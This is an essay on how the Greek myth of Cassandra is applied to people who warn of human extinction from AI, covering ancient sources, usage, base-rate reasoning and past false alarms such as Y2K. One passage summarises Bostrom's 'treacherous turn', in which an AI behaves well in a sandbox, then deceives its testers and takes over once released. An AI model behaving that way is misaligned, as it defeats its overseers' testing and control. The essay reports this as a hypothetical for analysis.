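# Cassandra as an image for people who warn of human extinction from AI

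## The myth of Cassandra and the modern use of her name

Some people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone have compared themselves to Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Sympathisers, journalists and critics have also used her name for them. Cassandra was a daughter of Priam, the king of Troy. In the usual telling, the god Apollo desired her and gave her the power to foresee the future. When she refused to sleep with him, he punished her by making nobody believe her prophecies, though they were still true. She foretold the destruction of Troy, but the Trojans ignored her, hauled a wooden horse full of Greek soldiers into the city, and lost the war that night. Agamemnon, who commanded the Greeks, took her home to Mycenae as a slave, and his wife Clytemnestra killed them both there.

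This version of the story combines accounts by authors who lived centuries apart. They disagree about what Cassandra did to bring on the curse, who else gave the same warning, and how much her listeners believed her. These differences affect how well the comparison fits anyone today.

### The ancient versions

Homer mentions Cassandra but gives her no prophetic powers, according to Ancient World Magazine's *Wretched Cassandra*. The earliest surviving version of the familiar story is Aeschylus's tragedy *Agamemnon*, from a little before the middle of the fifth century BC. In the play, Cassandra stands outside the palace at Argos with a chorus of old men while Clytemnestra prepares to murder the king inside. When the men ask how she got her gift of prophecy, she admits that she consented to Apollo and then broke her word. After that, she says in Herbert Weir Smyth's translation, "I could persuade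 no one of anything."

The old men's reply fits poorly with the popular image. They tell Cassandra that her prophecies "seem true enough" to them, but they mostly mean what she has said about the past. She has described an old crime of the house, in which Thyestes ate the flesh of his own children, and they marvel that a foreigner could know of it. Whenever she speaks of the future, they fail to understand her. Early in the scene she talks of a net and of a bull gored in a bath, and later of a lion who wallows in his bed and plots revenge. At last she tells them plainly that they will see Agamemnon dead. They hush her, pray that it may not happen, and ask what man is plotting it, although she has just been describing a woman. She protests that she knows Greek all too well. They answer that Apollo's oracles at Delphi are in Greek too and are still hard to understand.

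The old men of the chorus fail to understand Cassandra more than they disbelieve her, though they are also somewhat unwilling to hear her. They even accept that she is about to die, and pity her. When Agamemnon screams from inside the palace, they debate what to do. One wants to call out the townsfolk, another wants to burst in at once, and a third complains that they are wasting time. Despite Cassandra's plain warning and the scream that confirmed it, the last speakers prevail, arguing that groans are weak evidence and that the chorus should first find out for certain how the king is. The chorus then sees the bodies of Agamemnon and Cassandra.

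Apollodorus leaves out the broken promise in *The Library*, a handbook of myths from the first or second century AD that James George Frazer translated in 1921. In this version, Apollo promises to teach Cassandra prophecy in the hope of winning her. She learns the art but turns him down, and he strips her prophecy of the "power to persuade". Whether she broke a promise to Apollo or only refused him therefore depends on the author. Frazer's notes record stranger variants. In Servius, an ancient commentator on Virgil, Apollo takes away her persuasiveness by spitting into her mouth. Another commentator traces the gift to sacred serpents that licked Cassandra and her twin brother Helenus when they were children asleep in Apollo's temple. That account includes no bargain.

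In the story of the wooden horse, a second person joins Cassandra in warning the Trojans, who disagree about what to do. In the *Epitome*, a surviving summary of the lost ending of Apollodorus's handbook, the Trojans drag the horse to Priam's palace before deliberating. Cassandra tells them there are armed men inside, and Laocoön, a seer, confirms it. Some Trojans want to burn the horse and others want to throw it off a precipice, but most prefer to spare it as an offering sacred to a god. The majority prevails, and they go off to sacrifice and feast. Apollodorus does not explain whether Cassandra, Laocoön or their own suspicions moved the minority who wanted to destroy the horse.

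In book II of *The Aeneid*, Virgil gives nearly all of the warning to Laocoön. In A. S. Kline's 2002 translation Laocoön, now a priest of Neptune, runs down from the citadel shouting that the wooden horse hides Greeks, or is a machine to use against the walls, or conceals some other trick. He hurls a spear into its side, and the hollow belly groans. Aeneas, the Trojan survivor who narrates, thinks this would have saved Troy if the gods and the Trojans' own minds had not been set against it. Then shepherds bring in Sinon, a Greek who has let himself be captured. He tells the Trojans that the horse is an offering to Pallas (the goddess Athena), that the Greeks deliberately built it too big for the gates, and that Troy will fall if anyone harms it and triumph if it reaches the citadel. Two serpents come out of the sea and kill Laocoön and his sons. The Trojans conclude that he has been punished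 for striking a holy object, and they break open their own wall to let the horse in. It sticks four times on the threshold, and each time weapons clash inside it.

Cassandra speaks only once the horse stands on the citadel. Virgil gives her two lines and does not report her words. He mentions the god's decree that Trojans should never believe her, but the mistakes they have made by then can be explained without it. They had already heard a reasoned warning and the sound of metal from inside the horse. They went wrong because a skilled liar offered them a more convincing explanation and because they took the death of the man who warned them as proof that he was wrong.

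The accounts of her end differ less. According to Apollodorus, the Locrian Ajax raped her during the sack of Troy as she clung to the wooden image of Athena, and the Greeks then awarded her to Agamemnon. Apollodorus says that Clytemnestra and her lover Aegisthus together killed Agamemnon and Cassandra at Mycenae, while most of the other ancient writers Frazer lists say that Clytemnestra alone killed Cassandra.

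### What the modern image borrows

Most people who use the name today are not thinking of these variants. They take three things from the story: the warning is true, the listeners do not believe it, and the warner cannot prevent the disaster.

The most constant of these is that the warning is true. Cassandra is right in every version in which she prophesies, because her knowledge comes from a god, and Greek and Roman audiences already knew how Troy had ended. The characters around her cannot be sure that she is right, and in Aeschylus she has to try to convince them. She asks the old men whether she has hit the mark or is only "a door-to-door babbler", and she offers them the ancient crimes of the house as something they can check. They grant that she is right, but only about what they already know.

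Apollodorus and Virgil both state as a rule that Cassandra was not believed, but the ancient audiences shown listening to her, or to Laocoön, respond in more varied ways than the popular image suggests. The old men of Argos believe half of what she tells them and fail to follow the rest. The Trojans in the *Epitome* are divided, and those in Virgil waver until Sinon wins them over. A prophet could also go unheeded without being cursed. Apollodorus tells of Oenone, the first wife of the Trojan prince Paris, who had learned prophecy from the goddess Rhea and had offended nobody. She warned Paris not to sail to fetch Helen, the journey that started the war, but could not persuade him.

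Ancient sources differ on whether the third part, her powerlessness, follows from the second, the Trojans' disbelief. Virgil's Aeneas thinks Troy would have survived if the Trojans had believed Laocoön. Aeschylus's Cassandra tells the chorus that it makes no difference whether they believe her, since "What is to come, will come." In the handbook, King Priam believes a warning and acts on it, but Troy still burns. While Queen Hecuba was pregnant with Paris, she dreamed that she gave birth to a firebrand that burned down the city. Priam consulted his son Aesacus, an interpreter of dreams, who declared that the child would ruin the country and advised exposing it on a mountain. Priam ordered this, but a bear nursed the baby for five days, and the servant who had left it there found it alive and raised it as his own. In Euripides's *Andromache*, Cassandra herself gives a version of this warning,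 shrieking that the Trojans must kill the infant.

Belief, action and rescue therefore do not always occur together. Priam acted on Aesacus's advice, and it did not help. In contrast, the Cassandra of the later Greek poet Quintus Smyrnaeus tries to act without waiting for anyone to believe her. She seizes an axe and a burning torch and runs at the horse, but the Trojans stop her.

### From a princess to a common noun

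English speakers have used the name for living people for more than three centuries. Garg (2012), in the A.Word.A.Day newsletter entry *cassandra*, dates the earliest documented use of the common noun to 1670. (Merriam-Webster gives the fifteenth century, but that date is for the mythical princess.) An early example is the title of a pamphlet by the clergyman and controversialist Charles Leslie, *Cassandra. (But I hope not)* (1704), subtitled *Telling what will come of it*. Leslie takes the name but hopes it will not fit, which could happen if the disaster did not come or if readers believed him in time.

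In the 1931 preface to *Essays in Persuasion*, which collects twelve years of his writing on public affairs, the economist John Maynard Keynes called himself "a Cassandra who could never influence the course of events in time". He added that the prophecy had unfortunately been more successful than the persuasion. Keynes was claiming all three parts of the image: he was right, he failed to persuade, and events took their course. He could say with some confidence that he had been right because he was looking back.

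Keynes was using the name in what can be called its strict sense, to mean someone whose warning is true but not believed. Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two former US security officials, use it the same way in *Warnings* (2017), their book about experts whom decision-makers ignored. In the loose sense, a Cassandra is anyone who predicts disaster, rightly or wrongly.

Dictionaries mostly record the loose sense or something close to it. *The Nuttall Encyclopædia* (1907) recorded that people applied the name to "any one who entertains gloomy forebodings". Merriam-Webster's *Cassandra* gives "one that predicts misfortune or disaster", and its editors add that the label usually goes to people who *claim* to see doom coming. The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary*, under *Cassandra*, retains part of the myth, defining the word as a person who predicts something bad, "especially a person who is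 not believed". Garg's definition requires that the warnings go unheeded. None of these definitions requires the warning to be true, so ordinary usage has dropped the part of the story on which the ancient authors agree most firmly. The name can now apply to someone who is merely gloomy about the weather, as in an example from Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2011) about relatives who are convinced that it will rain on a graduation cookout.

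The other example there comes from a May 2011 *Wall Street Journal* article by Ben Levisohn about forecasts of a collapse in municipal bonds, the debt that American cities and states sell to investors. "The Cassandras were wrong," Levisohn wrote. Strictly speaking, the sentence contradicts itself, because Cassandra was always right. Readers would have taken the word loosely, and anyone who remembered the myth would also have noticed the sting in applying her name to forecasters who had been wrong.

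Critics can use the name ironically because it can mean a habitual pessimist as well as a true prophet. If it meant only a true prophet, a critic who called someone a Cassandra would be conceding the argument. The target can still answer that Cassandra was right about Troy. It is often unclear from the word alone whether a speaker means it as a compliment or a jibe.

Extinction warners are people who argue in public that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. They worry mainly about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that developers do not know how to make such a system reliably pursue what humans want, and that humans could not stop it if it pursued something else. Some think such a disaster is a serious risk, and others think it is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence. "Doomer" is an informal and often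 mocking word for an extinction warner. The best-known extinction warner is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, under an earlier name. The institute, based in Berkeley, California, spent years on the mathematics of making a superintelligence safe and now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building one.

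## Who calls whom a Cassandra in the AI debate

Clarke and Eddy wrote their article on Yudkowsky in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, as a guest commentary for the technology news site GeekWire. They described machine learning as a field still in its infancy. Yudkowsky told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew which. His remedy at the time was "friendly AI", a system with something like human ethics built in from the start. He thought it would be too late to add safeguards once an AI could rewrite itself, and he expected his own efforts to fail.

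Clarke and Eddy compare Yudkowsky to the people who had worked on the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger. They had warned of the failure that destroyed the shuttle in 1986 and killed seven astronauts. "They were right, they warned, and they were ignored," Clarke and Eddy write, and then ask, "Is Yudkowsky a modern-day Cassandra?" They don't answer the question, but ask whether there are others like him and move on.

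This is the strict sense of the name, with Challenger as the model. In 2017, though, the only part of the model that plainly fit Yudkowsky was that he had given a warning. Nobody could know whether he was right, and he was not altogether ignored, since the article lists Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk among those who shared his concern. Clarke and Eddy nevertheless expected people to pursue superintelligence relentlessly despite the warnings. Calling Yudkowsky a Cassandra gave readers a reason to listen to a man the article describes as divisive, when they had no way to check his forecast.

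### Warners on themselves

In December 2025, Robert Booth reported for the Guardian on AI safety researchers in Berkeley. He called them "modern-day Cassandras" and wrote that some had toyed with the name "the Cassandra fringe". This is the clearest case of people who warn of extinction applying the name to themselves, though only tentatively. The phrase is partly self-mocking, since "fringe" implies that most people in the industry do not share the group's view, but "Cassandra" suggests that the majority could be wrong.

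The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier given the name to an imaginary warner. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a scenario, also published separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, in which AI systems gradually take over trains, cars, factory robots and military vehicles. At first, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a drone fires on innocent people. Such accidents become rarer as the systems improve, and people conclude from sound data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a general AI that can improve itself, and they test it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the outside world. It behaves well, and its behaviour becomes more reassuring as they make it more intelligent.

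At this point, Bostrom writes, "any remaining Cassandra would have several strikes against her". Earlier alarmists have predicted intolerable harm from robots and been wrong every time. The measured trend is towards safety. Large industries depend on the technology, eminent scientists have built careers on it, and many people think national security requires it. The researchers have worked towards this moment for most of a century and will not abandon it now. Finally, the results of the sandbox tests are nearly as good as they could be. In Bostrom's scenario, the researchers then release the AI, and humanity is doomed.

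Bostrom calls what happens next a "treacherous turn". An AI cooperates while it is weak, then attacks without warning once it is strong enough to win. It need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It does this by being helpful and earning money until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. In either case, good behaviour in the sandbox is weak evidence of what the AI will do outside it.

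Bostrom can use the name in its strict sense because he invented the scenario and made his Cassandra right. No god has cursed her. The reasons to doubt her are ordinary, and together they might convince a careful listener. The scenario also contains Cassandras in the loose sense. Earlier in it, "shrill voices of doomsayers" predict many kinds of disaster, and the alarmists' record of false alarms is the first reason given for doubting the woman who turns out to be right. Bostrom never says that he is her, but his book warns about superintelligence, and a reader could easily see him in that role.

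### Sympathisers and reporters

Yudkowsky is called a Cassandra more often than anyone else. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called him one in January 2022, in an essay about Yudkowsky's debate with Richard Ngo, another figure in AI safety. Ngo had suggested that AIs built as tools for particular tasks might be safer than AIs with general intelligence, and Yudkowsky doubted it. *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022) opens with a short history of the field, which the SSC Podcast (2022) also carried. A few "weird transhumanists", people who hope that technology will carry humans past their biological limits, had started worrying about AI in the early 2000s. By 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities employed safety researchers, donors were generous, and everyone except Yudkowsky reported slow but encouraging progress. He had been "flitting around for the past few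 years, Cassandra-like", telling the others that their plans would fail and they were doomed.

The people who disbelieve this Cassandra are other safety researchers, rather than the public or the heads of AI companies. Most of them took up the problem because they too thought AI could be dangerous, but they reject his judgement that their solutions will not work. Alexander's tone is fond and teasing, and "flitting" makes the prophet slightly comic. The comparison describes how Yudkowsky behaves and how alone he is. It does not imply that his forecast is right, so it is closer to the loose sense. Alexander does take the danger seriously. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a critic of such forecasts, notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, which is a large risk but leaves survival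 more likely than not.

Transformer's review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) uses the name in its strict sense. It introduces Yudkowsky as a man with "all the makings of a figure from Greek tragedy". He set out to build a superhuman AI, realised that it might be deadly, and began warning people. His warnings attracted people who then tried to build it. Greg Brockman, who read him avidly, co-founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel, their first major backer. The reviewer hoped that the book would undo some of this, but concluded that it would not and that it might instead fix Yudkowsky's place as "a Cassandra, whose warnings were continually ignored until it was too late".

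The reviewer agrees with much of the warning, including the need to stop at some point unless somebody works out how to make advanced AI safe, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly explain why a superintelligence with strange goals would have to exterminate people, when humans have not exterminated monkeys. The reviewer's larger complaint is that the prose is smug, tortuous and too fond of parables. In the myth, Apollo took away Cassandra's power to persuade, but the reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares weakened their own by the way they wrote. If so, a better-written book could have been believed.

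The review also tells a story closer to that of Oedipus than Cassandra, since its Yudkowsky helps to bring about the disaster he is trying to prevent. The founders of the AI companies believed him about how powerful AI could become and built it anyway, rather as the old men of Argos accepted half of what Cassandra told them. Calling him a Cassandra fits the end of the story, in which nobody acts in time, but leaves out the years when some very influential people were listening.

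The blogger Axio drew nearly the opposite lesson in *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, a post of 12 September 2025 responding to a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky. Axio recalls hearing what the post describes as Yudkowsky's first public talk, given to five people at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001. Yudkowsky proposed a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would have absolute control as humanity's system operator and would stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. His listeners objected, in good humour, that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Axio sees the same absolutism in Yudkowsky's later demand that nobody build a superintelligence at all, and rejects the conclusion that doom is inevitable.

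Still, according to the summary in the blog's archive, Yudkowsky "deserves credit as Cassandra" for making the world take the risk seriously. Axio uses the name loosely. The Cassandra of myth was right and was not believed, whereas Axio thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about where events must lead but has persuaded a great many people that the danger deserves attention. The name compliments him for raising the alarm early, though Axio disputes nearly everything he wants done about it.

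### Critics

Critics who use the name ironically are hard to find. The clearest example is the subheading of Émile P. Torres's Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (June 2024), which calls "wannabe Cassandras" some of the AI industry's biggest champions. Torres is a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction. An editor may have written the subheading, but it matches the article's argument that nobody has done more to speed up the race to build human-level AI than the people who say it could kill everyone.

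Torres supports this with examples of who funded and met whom. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has called advanced AI by far the biggest risk of the century, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems. He also invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in 2006. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010. Hassabis afterwards followed Thiel home to ask for money, and Thiel put $1.85 million into DeepMind. Torres compares the doomers to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then says the only way to avoid drowning is to make him captain.

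The insult "wannabe" Cassandra relies on the strict sense of the name. It describes someone who covets the standing of a true prophet, since nobody wants to be a mere pessimist. The *Wall Street Journal*'s line about wrong Cassandras in the bond market instead criticised a forecast. Torres is also sceptical of the forecast, but mainly attacks the warners' claim to be heard and their conduct, including their part in bringing about the technology they warn about, whereas Cassandra had no part in building the Trojan horse.

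Torres and Transformer's reviewer tell much of the same history, including a jibe from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to advance the technology he feared. The reviewer calls this history a tragedy and sincerely describes Yudkowsky as a Cassandra, while Torres says it "looks like a farce". They disagree about how much the people giving the warnings are to blame and whether anyone should still listen to them.

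The debate grew much louder in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Since then, it has been harder to find people comparing the warners to Cassandra than using rival images. Ioan Marc Jones, writing for the British campaign Pull the Plug, chose the boy who cried wolf. His *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) accuses people in the industry of "criti-hype", which means advertising a technology's power through frightening criticisms of it. His complaint about the audience is the reverse of Cassandra's, because he thinks journalists have been too ready to believe the warnings and have repeated them without asking for evidence. He also fears that exaggerated warnings will leave the public unsure what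 to believe. In the fable, the wolf does come in the end, and the boy, like Cassandra, gives a true warning that nobody believes.

The word "sirens" in the title of the philosopher Sasha Mudd's *Prospect* essay, *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (Mudd, 2026), could mean alarms or the singers in Greek myth whose song lured sailors to their deaths. Mudd borrows an idea from Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima about the "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. People may accept that some chain of events could kill everyone and still not feel that it could happen. On this account, a warning can go unheeded even if the person giving it is neither cursed nor a bad writer. Pinker took his title from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war.

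### Which sense each group relies on

People who warn of extinction and their closer sympathisers rely on the strict sense of Cassandra, because only a true prophet's name gives a warning authority. But that sense commits them to an outcome nobody has yet seen, and most of them hedge when they use it. Clarke and Eddy put it in a question, Bostrom put it in a story whose ending he controlled, and Transformer's reviewer wrote that the book "may" make Yudkowsky a Cassandra.

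Writers who want to describe a warner without endorsing the forecast use the name more loosely. Alexander uses it to convey isolation and persistence, and Axio uses it to give credit for having spoken early. The one clearly ironic use relies on the strict sense to deny that the warners deserve the name. Booth's "modern-day Cassandras" is the hardest to classify because it could carry either sense, with no question mark or "may" to qualify it.

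## What the image does in an argument, and where it fails

Calling someone a Cassandra for warning of human extinction from AI suggests that the warning is true and that the people who doubt it are at fault. It also suggests that only the disaster will settle the matter and that nobody will act in time. People who use the name seldom argue for any of this.

### The name assumes that the warning is true

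In the strict sense of the name, the argument runs as follows:

1. Cassandra's warnings were true, though nobody believed them.
2. This warner is a Cassandra.
3. So this warning is true, and people should believe it.

The conclusion follows, but only because the second premise already assumes that the warner is right. That is the point in dispute, so the argument begs the question. Using the name in the loose sense avoids this circularity, but then the name is no evidence that the warning is true. A speaker who gets agreement to the name in the loose sense and then draws the conclusion in the strict sense has changed the name's meaning partway through the argument.

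Opponents can make the same mistake. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers why people call AI a threat to human existence. "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," he writes. He suggests as reasons the memory of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic government, and the large audiences that frightening stories attract online. These may well explain why people would believe a false claim, but they cannot show that the claim is false.

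One reply is that people who call themselves Cassandras are describing how it feels to be ignored rather than arguing about AI, so their reasoning isn't circular. Before chatbots made the subject familiar, many who raised the danger with established academics and institutions were ignored or scoffed at, and some in the field now speak of that experience as a kind of trauma. "The Cassandra fringe", the half-joking label from Berkeley, can be read as an expression of that experience. But describing the feeling gives a listener no reason to think again, because somebody who was ignored and wrong would have felt much the same.

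Calling someone a Cassandra can also be a way of asking people to hear them out, which is roughly how Clarke and Eddy used the name for Yudkowsky. Experts have dismissed some people who turned out to be right, so dismissal alone does not show that a warner is wrong. This argument is sound but weak, because it shows only that the warner could be right, and few opponents deny that. It persuades by reminding people of cases such as Challenger. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, notes that Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. That comparison instead reminds people of panics that came to nothing, and neither set of cases shows which one AI belongs in.

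### Disbelief can be reasonable

Apollo's curse ensured that the Trojans would not believe Cassandra, so their doubts were no evidence against her. If a modern warner is also a Cassandra, we should expect people to reject the warning, and each new sceptic seems to confirm the comparison. But people also reject false warnings, so disbelief would support a warning only if people disbelieved true warnings more often than false ones. If they are even slightly better than chance at telling the two apart, their disbelief counts a little against the warning.

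There is also an explanation of disbelief that needs neither a curse nor any fault in the hearer. The following numbers are illustrative and are not estimates about AI. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible disasters to worry about, and that 10 of them (1 in 100) are real. Warners sound the alarm over 90% of the real ones, which makes 9 true warnings. They also sound it over 10% of the 990 unreal ones, which makes 99 false alarms. The public hears 108 warnings, of which 9 are true:

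(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083

The base rate, or share of warnings that turn out true, is therefore about 8%, or 1 in 12. These warners are good at their work, since they catch nine in ten real dangers and keep quiet about nine in ten unreal ones. But a rational hearer who knows only these figures should think any particular warning is probably false. That hearer will disbelieve all nine true warners, and each of them will be a Cassandra in the strict sense, although nobody has treated them stupidly or unfairly.

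The share of warnings that are true depends on the numbers assumed. If 100 of the 1,000 dangers were real, half of the warnings would be true. If only 10 were real but the warners raised false alarms over just 1% of the unreal ones, about 48% would be true. A hearer therefore has good reason to ask how often people like this warner have been wrong before, and whether they would have sounded the alarm even if the danger were not real.

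The best reply on the warner's behalf is that people can have good reason to act on a warning they don't believe, a possibility that the popular image leaves out. Suppose that a precaution always works and costs the same for each of the 108 warnings. Taking it every time would prevent 9 disasters, which is worthwhile if each disaster would cost more than 12 times as much as the precaution. If the precaution works only half the time, each disaster would have to cost more than 24 times as much. People insure their houses against fire even though the chance of a fire is much lower than 9 in 108.

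This reasoning is harder to apply to extinction, because the loss is so large that almost any probability would seem to justify almost any precaution. eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* (2005) objects to similar reasoning about Y2K on the grounds that some horror is always remotely possible, and people who took every such possibility seriously would spend their days in bunkers. Precautions against AI also have drawbacks, such as delaying whatever good the technology would do. So the two sides still have to argue about how likely the disaster is, and calling the warner a Cassandra does not help them do that.

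### How people respond to unreliable sources

Psychologists have studied whether people weigh a source's record in this way. *False prophets and Cassandra's curse* (Pilditch, Madsen and Custers, 2019) distinguishes judging a report by how credible its source seems from testing the claim first-hand. Nobody can test a warning of human extinction against the final outcome, so the warner's credibility matters more than usual.

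*Disinformation elicits learning biases* reports two experiments, with 104 and 204 participants, that directly tested how a source's credibility affects learning. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of options that paid out at different rates, like slot machines. Their only information about whether they had won came from "feedback agents", who told the truth 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. The experimenters told participants how truthful each agent was and quizzed them on it beforehand. In both experiments, participants changed their beliefs more when the agent was more credible. Feedback about a win or a loss that is true half the time is no more useful than a coin toss, so an ideal learner would ignore it, but in one of the experiments participants still learned from it.

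Another experiment, reported in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, used "psychics" who predicted whether participants would win a lottery. Participants changed their beliefs more when the psychic had an accurate record. Whether the psychic predicted a win or a loss also mattered, but much less (an effect size of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Participants in both studies behaved roughly like the rational hearer in the example, and when they departed from that standard in the first study, they were too trusting. People may even lean towards believing bad news. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* found that participants more readily judged statements true when they described hazards than when they described benefits. These findings count against the idea that audiences naturally dismiss warnings of disaster. However,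 participants in the first two studies had clear information about how reliable each source was, and no one has a comparable record for forecasts of extinction.

Hearers can still be at fault. Philosophers call it "testimonial injustice" when a hearer gives someone's word less credit than it deserves, often out of prejudice. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (De Bruin, 2025) examines how such a low opinion can help make itself true. Something similar may have happened to some people who warn of extinction, though much of the research de Bruin draws on concerns racial discrimination, a far graver matter. After years of being scoffed at, some warners came to despise mainstream institutions and withdrew into small, hostile groups, which must have made them less persuasive. To show that the hearers were unfair, though, a warner has to point to the arguments or evidence they ignored, not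 just to their disbelief.

### The dispute over past warnings

Estimating the base rate requires counting how past warnings turned out. Lewis calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that the earlier ones all proved wrong. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity followed instead. Writers in the early 1970s thought that the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit warned that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Covid-19, by Lewis's figure, killed 7 million over three years.

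Lewis's list is weaker than it looks. The pundit who warned of a pandemic was right that one could kill millions, and one arrived within a year or so. Lewis also includes the "zombie apocalypse", which was never a serious forecast. He sets nuclear weapons apart as the one technology that could have ended in catastrophe, but people warned of nuclear war too, so a fair count would include it. The famine and population forecasts are his best examples, because they were serious and confident and gave dates by which anyone could check them.

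Others claim more broadly that people have always expected new technology to end the world. The investor Sarah Guo told a panel at the DealBook Summit that this had happened with "everything from trains to electricity". It is hard to find anyone who expected that of trains or electricity. Victorian doctors did speculate that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several people died, but these were fears of local harm. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse to just after the First World War. Before that, intellectuals had worried that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. The relevant record is therefore about a century long and contains far fewer cases than Guo implied.

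Algon33 challenges the record differently, arguing that many of the prophets we now mock were right about what would be lost, and that we do not notice because we no longer value it. Socrates, for example, argued that writing would weaken people's memories, and people today do recite much less poetry from memory than the ancients did. This is a fair point about warnings of cultural decline, but it gives little support to warnings of extinction, which are a different kind of claim. Anyone can also pick examples to suit either side, so settling the dispute requires a sample of warnings that neither side chose.

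The nearest thing to one comes from environmental and health regulation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a European Environment Agency report, examines the common complaint that precaution leads governments to regulate risks that do not exist. The report looked at 88 supposed examples. According to Irish Environment, it found that only four were false alarms: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. In about 30 of the others, the evidence pointed to a real risk. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticised an earlier version of this count. Cox welcomed the attempt to measure false alarms but thought the criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real".

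If the count is right, it suggests that people are too quick to call something a false alarm, though it does not show that 84 of the 88 warnings were true, since some cases remained uncertain. But these were mostly hazards that scientists could measure in people, animals or crops, so the count is weak evidence about a danger that has no precedent. A record of past extinction warnings would not help much either, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true.

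Some critics say that people who warn of extinction from AI already have a bad record. They often cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing GPT-2, an early language model that proved harmless by later standards. But OpenAI was worried about disinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Critics also cite proposals for strict controls on models no more powerful than some that companies had already released without disaster. These proposals may have been unwise, but asking for a precaution is different from predicting disaster without it. In the worked example, someone who urges precautions after every warning may be right to do so each time, even though they will seem wrong eleven times in twelve.

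Warnings that seem wrong can still make people less responsive to later ones. Designers of workplace alarms usually set them to go off at the slightest irregularity, so most of the alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting cry-wolf effect, in which operators lose trust in the system and respond more slowly or less often. The evidence is mixed, though. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving-simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to comply and others in which the number of false alarms made little difference. People hear all these alarms repeatedly and get quick feedback, so the findings are an imperfect guide to how the public will treat a rare warning of human extinction.

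The harm may also extend to other people who warn about AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants much more work on AI safety but rejects forecasts that human-level AI is only two or three years away. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he complains that "doomsday noise" has drowned out calmer predictions and has made AI companies more powerful than they deserve to be. Like Jones, he thinks too many people believed the warnings.

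### Vindication only through disaster

In the myth, the fall of Troy proves Cassandra right. If the Trojans had burned the horse, some of them would probably have said afterwards that she had made them destroy an offering for no reason. A warning that people heed in time can look just like a false alarm, because nobody sees what would have happened if they hadn't acted.

The best-known modern example is Y2K, the year 2000 computer bug. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) traces it to the 1960s, when memory was expensive and programmers saved space by recording only the last two digits of each year. Asked in 2000 for the age of somebody born in 1950, such a program would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. It might then carry on, fill a database with errors or stop working, and it was nearly impossible to predict which. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first warning in 1971,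 advising "extreme caution" with two-digit years, and in 1979 he said outright that programs might fail in 2000. The concern did not become widespread until a few years before 2000.

By then Bemer had been a Cassandra for more than two decades, but governments and companies eventually acted. Most estimates put American spending at about $100 billion, $8.5 billion of it federal, according to the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*. The failures that still occurred were mostly small. Communications of the ACM's *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* mentions cash machines that refused service and a video shop whose computer dated a customer's rental to 1900 and calculated a late fee of $91,250.

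People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. eWeek says they did not, and concludes that people should be especially sceptical of worst-case predictions about technology. It singles out Richard Clarke, who later wrote *Warnings* with Eddy. Sceptics also point out that countries which spent little seemed to fare just as well. Defenders answer that those countries had fewer old computers and used software that American and other Western companies had already repaired. *Y2K*, a post introducing a talk by the software engineer Martyn Thomas, adds that the bug did cause a lot of critical infrastructure to fail, but during testing.

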